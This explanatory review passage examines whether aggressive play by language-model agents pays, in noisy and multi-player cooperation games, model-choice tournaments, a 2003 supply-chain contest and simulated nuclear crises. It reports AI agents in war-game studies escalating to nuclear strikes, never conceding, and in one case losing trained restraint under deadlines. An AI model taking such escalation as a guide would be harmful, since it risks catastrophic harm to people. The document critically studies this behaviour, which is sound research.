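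For Claude Sonnet 4.6's default prompt, noise raised the share of runs won by aggression from 12% to 60%. Aggression could still have been the worse policy, because the Moran formula gives it 60% of runs from this starting point even if cooperative agents always earn 5% more than aggressive ones. Without noise, cooperative agents in the same position earned about 65% more. The most likely explanation is that noise removed most of cooperation's advantage, so the outcome depended mainly on chance and the starting numbers. The paper gives no payoffs for the noisy games, so this is an inference from how often each attitude won. The models also wrote separate strategies for those games, which could account for part of the change.

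Noise can erase the advantage of a cooperative strategy over an aggressive one, as tit-for-tat shows. Without noise, two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round and earn 3 each per round, while two players that open with a defection and then copy each other earn 1. With noise, one accidental defection between tit-for-tat players starts a chain of retaliation that lasts until another accident changes the pattern. Over a long match, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each player averages 2.25. The players that open with a defection also average 2.25, because accidents soon erase the effect of the opening move.

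Willis and colleagues published noisy payoffs for the two older models. Aggressive strategies earned less than cooperative ones against both kinds of opponent, except for one tie. Even so, aggressive takeovers were often more frequent than they had been without noise. For ChatGPT-4o with self-critique, the advantage of cooperative agents in a population with eight aggressive ones fell from 14% to 7%, and aggressive takeovers rose from 49% to 63%. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accident. This would also help explain why the payoffs moved closer together.

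### Selfish strategies in larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 4 or 64 agents instead of pairs and found much less cooperation. As before, the prompt set the attitude of each strategy, either "collective", which puts the group's welfare first, or "selfish", which puts the agent's own welfare first. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in total.

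Each game lasted 20 rounds:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players.
- In the collective risk game, each player again keeps or contributes 1 point. Everyone receives 2 points if at least half of the group contributes.
- In the common pool game, each player takes a small or a large share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the large share in the same round, the stock disappears for good.

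The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. After playing in several randomly formed groups, each user compared payoffs with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user had earned more. Users occasionally switched at random. The table gives averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

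| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies dominated all three games in groups of 64. In groups of four, collective users were a majority only in the common pool game, but welfare was much higher in all three games than in groups of 64.

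Selfish strategies were not always destructive. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to payoff differences, Gemini's selfish strategies reached 87% of the population in the common pool game with groups of four, and welfare rose to 94%. These strategies put their own payoff first, but in small groups they harvested little enough to preserve the stock.

### Why pairs and crowds gave different results

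Group size changes the payoffs directly. A player who contributes 1 point in the public goods game gets back 2/n points in a group of n, a net loss of 0.50 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. In the common pool game, one player who takes the large share from a full stock gains 2 points at once. If everyone shows restraint afterwards, the damage to the stock reduces that player's later payoff by about 0.70 points in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

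In the collective risk game, by contrast, contributing is a best response when exactly one more contribution would reach the threshold, because the player gives up 1 point and gains 2. If each of the other players contributes half the time, the chance of this is 37.5% in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64.

Anonymity probably matters too. In the two-player game, a player can retaliate against the opponent that defected. In the larger games, a player sees only how many others cooperated in the last round, so it can retaliate only by defecting against everyone. In a group of 64, one player's retaliation has little effect on the player who provoked it. Willis and colleagues kept play anonymous in both group sizes, so their results do not separate the effect of anonymity from the others.

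The copying rules also differ. The Moran process ran with 12 agents until one attitude had taken over, so chance played a large role. In the 2026 study, a user whose payoff was 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, copied the other with a probability of 52.5%. That bias is small, but it can decide the outcome over 512 users and 2,000 generations. Willis and colleagues tried weaker and stronger selection, and welfare was still lower in the larger groups. They did not try the Moran rule in these games, so the effect of changing the rule is unknown.

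The direct effect of group size on payoffs may explain cooperation in groups of four better than group selection, which is the explanation Willis and colleagues give. In their account, small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective users by chance, and these groups do so well that others copy them. If a few lucky groups were the main cause, playing more games per generation should weaken the effect by averaging out the luck. But when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games from 4 to 16, the share of collective users hardly changed.

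Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini, so the choice of models cannot account for the whole contrast. With the default prompt, its aggressive strategies took over only 2% of balanced two-player populations. In groups of 64, users of its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. However, the instructions also differed. Telling a model to put its own welfare first gives it a goal, which is closer to asking for a best response than telling it to behave aggressively.

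### Choosing which model will play

In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers told each model to maximise its own points, without instructing it to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They had each model play against every other model and entered the average payoffs in a table. They then treated the table as a game in which each user chooses a model to play for them.

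One of their games was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The table below shows each model's average payoff against an equal mix of the six models, and against the population that remained after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, in which models with higher payoffs gain users.

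| Model | One round: equal mix | One round: final population | Repeated: equal mix | Repeated: final population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 1.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.47 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.19 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 1.80 |

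In the one-round game, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. A user who picked GPT-4o in the final population earned 0.47, but could have earned 1.00 by switching to a model that defects. There is no need to search for a better policy outside the table, because the full game has only two actions and defecting always earns more. Defection was therefore a best response, even though mutual defection pays everyone half as much as mutual cooperation.

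In the repeated game, the models could see the last three rounds, and the chance of playing another round was 80%. If a player defects once and its partner responds by defecting for three rounds, the player gains 1 point immediately and then loses 1 point in each of those rounds that takes place. The expected loss is 0.80 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95 points, which is more than the gain, so cooperation can be a best response. The average payoff rose from 1.77 in the equal mix to 1.98 in the final population, where almost all play was cooperative.

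Tewolde and colleagues also tested a mediator, which can act for players who delegate their decision to it, and contracts, which make players pay each other based on their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each brought the final average to the full 2 points. The same kind of selection that spread defection in the one-round game spread cooperation once the rules gave players a reason to cooperate.

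Repetition had much less effect when players changed partners every round. Even when players could see their new partner's record, average payoffs were only about 1.4. The researchers could not build a model-choice table for this version because a model's payoff no longer came from matches against one other model at a time.

The model that earns the most against one population may not earn the most against another. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the highest average payoff in the equal mix, 1.78, but earned 1.47 in the final population, where two other models earned more. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences in individual scores are unreliable. The difference between the one-round and repeated games is much larger than this uncertainty.

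### Responding to the final population

None of these population studies trained or wrote a new best response to the final population. The Moran process only copies attitudes already present. Random switching in the 2026 study draws from strategies the models have already written, and users in *CoopEval* choose among six existing models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies replicator dynamics to three types of program-writing agent with different objectives, which can only change how common each type is.

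A population in which aggression has died out may therefore still be vulnerable to some aggressive strategies. Suppose the surviving cooperative programs retaliate only after two defections in a row. A program that defects every other round would earn 5 and 3 alternately, an average of 4, while the cooperative programs earn 3 with each other. If none of the 25 aggressive programs does this, the simulation cannot show that this strategy outscores cooperation.

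The test would be fairly easy to run on strategies written as code. Researchers could give a language model the surviving programs and ask it to write one that earns as much as possible against them, as Hennes and colleagues did in poker and Rock-Paper-Scissors.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* comes closest to testing whether learned aggression is a best response, and its models learned their aggression from reward. They played two games about dividing items and an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the moves were renamed A and B to make the game harder to recognise. The models tended to cooperate at first, but after ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards, their average payoffs fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. As with any mutual defection, the low payoffs do not show that either player was making a mistake.

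The study also froze individual agents and trained new ones against them. Greedy agents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily. The Advantage Alignment algorithm made the study's own agents harder to exploit. It favours actions that help the other player when the agent's recent results have been better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player when those results have been worse. New agents trained against a frozen policy produced by this algorithm learned to cooperate with it, which is evidence that aggression did not earn more reward than cooperation against that policy.

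## Aggression observed in tournaments and crisis simulations

Tournaments and simulated crises often produce aggressive agents, but the results show only how those agents did against the opponents they met, not what a less aggressive policy would have earned in the same position. Researchers later made that comparison for the 2003 trading contest mentioned at the start, but nobody appears to have made it yet for recent nuclear crisis simulations with language models.

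### The rush to buy components

In the 2003 Trading Agent Competition, six programs at a time ran computer factories for a simulated year. They bought parts from the same eight suppliers and sold PCs to the same customers, and their score was their profit. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament* (Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2004) describes how the contest turned into a race to buy parts on the first day.

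A supplier charged half its base price while all its capacity was free, and raised the price as orders filled that capacity. Parts were therefore at their cheapest on the first day. A program that ordered heavily that day got cheap parts and left its rivals with higher prices and later deliveries, but it had to order before it knew how many PCs customers would want. If several programs did this and demand turned out to be low, they all had to sell their PCs cheaply.

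Teams noticed the opportunity during the preliminary rounds. One program, TacTex, asked every supplier for 8,000 of each part, and by the second seeding round most programs were buying aggressively. Deep Maize, the program that Estelle and colleagues had entered, was not one of them. All the programs that placed above it were buying aggressively.

For the second semifinal, the Deep Maize team switched to a blocking strategy. On the first day, their program asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each part, or 170 days' worth of production. Suppliers set aside capacity for the whole request while they waited for a reply, so they had little to offer programs whose requests they handled later that day. Deep Maize then accepted only what each supplier could deliver by day 30, at most 14,000 units.

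The contest results suggest that blocking worked. In the semifinal heat with Deep Maize, orders from first-day requests averaged 27,377 units per part and supplier, and programs made an average profit of $7.02 million. In the other heat, these orders averaged 70,744 units and programs lost an average of $17.51 million. But the heats also differed in their programs and customer demand. When Estelle and colleagues pooled all the semifinal and final games, the advantage of games with blocking was only marginally significant. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that a tournament covers only one path through the possible combinations of agents.

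### Testing whether the rush paid

Estelle and colleagues then ran controlled simulations with three versions of Deep Maize. The aggressive version ordered heavily on the first day, the baseline treated it like any other day, and the third was the blocker. They ran at least 30 games for each combination of aggressive and baseline versions, with and without a blocker, and corrected the profits for differences in demand.

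| | No blocker | One blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibria in which each program has a fixed strategy | 4 aggressive, 2 baseline | 0, 2 or 4 aggressive, the rest baseline |
| Probability of aggression when all non-blockers use the same mixture | 82% | 3% or 99% |
| Average profit in those mixed equilibria | −$9.59 million | $5.92 million or $7.01 million |
| Largest possible regret when all non-blockers use the same mixture | $10.6 million | $0.97 million |

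Without a blocker, the only equilibrium with fixed strategies had four aggressive programs. This implies that aggressive buying earned more than the baseline when up to three of a program's five rivals were also aggressive and less when four or five were, a pattern that resembles the game of Chicken.

Aggression was therefore a best response for most of the field, at least among these two strategies, but each additional aggressive program reduced the six programs' combined profit by an average of $20.9 million. Four aggressive programs cost the group about $84 million.

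With a blocker present, a program's choice between the two strategies hardly mattered, and average profits were positive. When every program could also choose to block, all four equilibria with fixed strategies contained between one and three blockers, so blocking was also a best response. Blocking is aggressive in that it shuts rivals out of the suppliers' first-day capacity, but it raised profits across the field. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005) describes blocking as moving the field from a self-destructive equilibrium to a more profitable one.

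People designed these strategies, so the case does not show whether a learning algorithm would have found them. The table also leaves out other ways of buying parts. None of the three strategies copies the approach of RedAgent, the contest winner, which coped with blocking by buying parts throughout the year. A program that placed moderate orders on the first day might also have earned more than either the aggressive or the baseline version.

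### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other side's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

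The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a score hidden from the models, ranging from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Returning to the starting position scored 0, all-out conventional war 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that got far enough ahead won immediately.

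Eight of the 30 actions were forms of accommodation or withdrawal, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, although strategic nuclear war was rare.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table excludes wins in games a model played against itself.

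| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. With a deadline, its median peak score rose from 175 to 900 and its win rate from 0 to 75%. Payne suggests that its safety training had produced restraint that was hard to overcome but broke down when defeat became certain.

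The figure of 900 somewhat overstates what GPT-5.2 chose, because accidents in the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 in two games, but it had chosen 950 and 725. Using those values, the median would be about 790, assuming it had not chosen anything higher earlier in the same games. A study of whether aggression is a best response should record both the chosen action and the resulting one, because the choice describes the policy and any accident that follows counts against its payoff.

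### Why the wins do not settle the question

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more in games with deadlines, but escalation may not explain the wins, because the scenarios and rules also differed. The games without deadlines were about alliances and shifts in power. Those with deadlines included one whose prompt contained the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." A game with a deadline also ended on a fixed turn, and whoever held more territory then won. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

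GPT-5.2 also faced Gemini more often in the games with deadlines. This cannot explain the whole change, because GPT-5.2 went from three losses to three wins against Claude alone.

The other two models' results make it harder to attribute the wins to escalation. Claude escalated about as much with a deadline as without one, but its win rate was 33% with a deadline and 100% without. In the games with deadlines, all three models had similar average action scores, yet GPT-5.2 won about twice as often as the others. Its advantage may have come from surprise, since in several games it held back until near the end and its opponents expected it to continue doing so. A policy that escalated from the first turn might not have won as often.

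The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins were distributed at random across its 12 games against other models, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

The rules generally favoured escalation, because the side with the higher action score gained territory. However, until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted as 350 instead of 850, so a limited strike, at 450, gained more territory. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces. Even so, for any given action by the opponent, conceding always left a side with less territory that turn than standing firm. Conceding could help only later, by preserving forces or changing how the opponent behaved. The models' refusal to concede may therefore have been a sensible response to the rules, or a habit from training that would have persisted under other rules.

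Escalation usually did not make opponents back down. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes.

A win also counts the same whether or not cities survive, so it isn't the payoff a state would care about. Between GPT-5.2's two sets of games, its win rate rose from 0 to 75% and the rate of strategic nuclear war rose from 0 to 25%. Suppose its change in policy fully explains both increases. If a win has a value of 1 and such a war has a value of −L, escalation changes the expected payoff by 0.75 − 0.25L. This is positive only if a nuclear war is less than three times as bad as a win is good.

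Payne did not build this kind of payoff into the simulation. In some games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 described its objective as recovering territory while avoiding nuclear use. Its restraint could have been a good policy for that objective, even though the model lost.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compares six language models with groups of students who received the same briefings and choices in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, when both models and students tended to choose more severe actions. The researchers note that agreement with people does not measure whether a choice was strategically optimal, so the comparison does not supply the missing payoff either.

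### Same rules, different wording

Rewording the instructions cannot change which policies are best responses if the payoffs and the opponents' policies stay the same. Several studies have found that wording changes how often language models escalate, although not all of them kept the opponents the same.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game in which Mistral-7B, a small model, played all eight countries. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting. This reduced the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking the model to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%.

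A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks words. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut escalation by 48%. Much of the original escalation therefore depended on the model sometimes picking less likely words.

Each version ran only ten times, and every change applied to all eight countries at once. A country's best response may change when its neighbours are calmer, so the original and the calmer behaviour could each have been reasonable in its own setting. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, so their results cannot show whether the calmer countries did better.

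Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, avoided the problem of changing opponents by fixing everything except the final move. A model advised a country, Alpha, in the last of ten rounds, and the first nine were the same in every run. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival did not, so launching them guaranteed a win with no retaliation. The prompt told the model to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. The table shows how often two of the models launched.

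| Alpha's position | Sonnet 4.6, English | Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Opus 4.6, English | Opus 4.6, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% | 90% | 43% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Far ahead, and will win anyway | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether holding back is a mistake depends on Alpha's position, although Touchent describes launching as always optimal. When Alpha is far ahead, both choices win. If only winning matters, both are therefore best responses, and the fall from 40% to 0 does not lower the payoff. When Alpha is losing, holding back gives up a certain win, so by the same measure Opus made a mistake in 57% of its Japanese runs and 10% of its English ones. If the payoff also depended on lives lost, holding back could be the best response in all three positions.

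The language Sonnet reasoned in affected its launch rate more than the language of the prompt did. When Alpha was far ahead, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs if an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% if the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. With the English prompt alone, it launched in 40%. The effect was not universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

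A change in wording can also alter what a model assumes about the situation. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play six parties to a dispute over Greenland. In the English-language runs, escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6% of choices when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Such a prompt gives a player reason to expect more hostility from the others, and a harsher policy may be the best response to that expectation.

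When the prompt instead stressed international law and self-determination, the rate was 10.9%. Adl and Williams conclude that legal framing strongly reduces escalation. But the rate was almost the same with the neutral prompt, so this comparison does not show that legal framing calms the models. The data are also seriously flawed because a mock program, not a language model, appears to have produced some of the games. The researchers classified 2,185 of the 2,572 English games as real but calculated these rates from all 2,572.

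Adl and Williams also estimated how much weight each model gives to material gain, fairness, norms and other concerns. They assumed that a model chooses an action more often when it values that action more, and found the weights that best explain its choices. This method can describe a consistent pattern of behaviour, but it cannot test whether escalation is a mistake, because it treats the choices as evidence of what the model values.

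In the escalation scenarios of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a sentence about a threat to the nation's existence always appears with another cue, so its separate effect is unknown. Payne's games have a similar problem, because some of the scenarios with deadlines also describe a threat to national survival.

These results weaken the case that language models escalate because it is a best response. The models had not trained on the payoffs of these games, so nothing had selected their aggression for success in them. If a change in wording alone moves a model from rarely launching to nearly always launching, at least one of those policies is not a best response, unless launching and not launching are equally good or the wording changed the model's goal. For a language model, the policy being tested is therefore the model together with its prompt and settings, and a result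 for one prompt may not hold for another.

### A deviation test for crisis agents

Researchers could adapt the direct test described earlier for trained agents. For Payne's simulation, it would have these steps:

1. Define the payoff before running any games, for example as territory gained minus a cost for each nuclear strike. Repeating the analysis with several costs would show where the answer changes.
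2. Freeze the opponent by fixing its model version, prompt and temperature.
3. Run the original escalating policy against it, and record its payoff and the actions it chose.
4. Replace the original policy with restrained ones. One could use the same model but remove every action above all-out conventional war. Others could match the opponent's last action without exceeding it, or offer a small concession first.
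5. Use the same scenarios, starting positions and accident rules for every policy. Run each scenario both with and without a deadline, changing nothing else in the prompt.

Removing actions from the list is better than asking the model to be peaceful, because that request could also change how it negotiates or what it tries to achieve. The last step separates the effect of the deadline from the effect of escalation. If GPT-5.2 faced a deadline without access to nuclear weapons and still won just as often, its escalation would not explain the wins. Repeating the test with several versions of the prompt would show whether the result depends on the wording.

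The test would need far more than 21 games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two win rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games.

| Difference to detect | Games per policy |
|---|---|
| 75% wins or 50% | 55 |
| 60% wins or 50% | 385 |
| 55% wins or 50% | about 1,560 |
| Nuclear war in 4% of games or 2% | about 1,140 |

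Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one would therefore take 770 games across two policies, or about 12,000 turns at the average length of Payne's games. The last row matters most when the payoff includes the harm from a nuclear war. Doubling a small risk of war could outweigh a large increase in wins, but a study big enough to detect the increase in wins might be too small to detect the change in risk.

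No later study appears to have run this test on crisis agents. The closest is the *Welfare Diplomacy* experiment, which had a defined payoff and replaced one of seven peaceful players with an aggressive one. A crisis test would instead replace an aggressive player with a restrained one.
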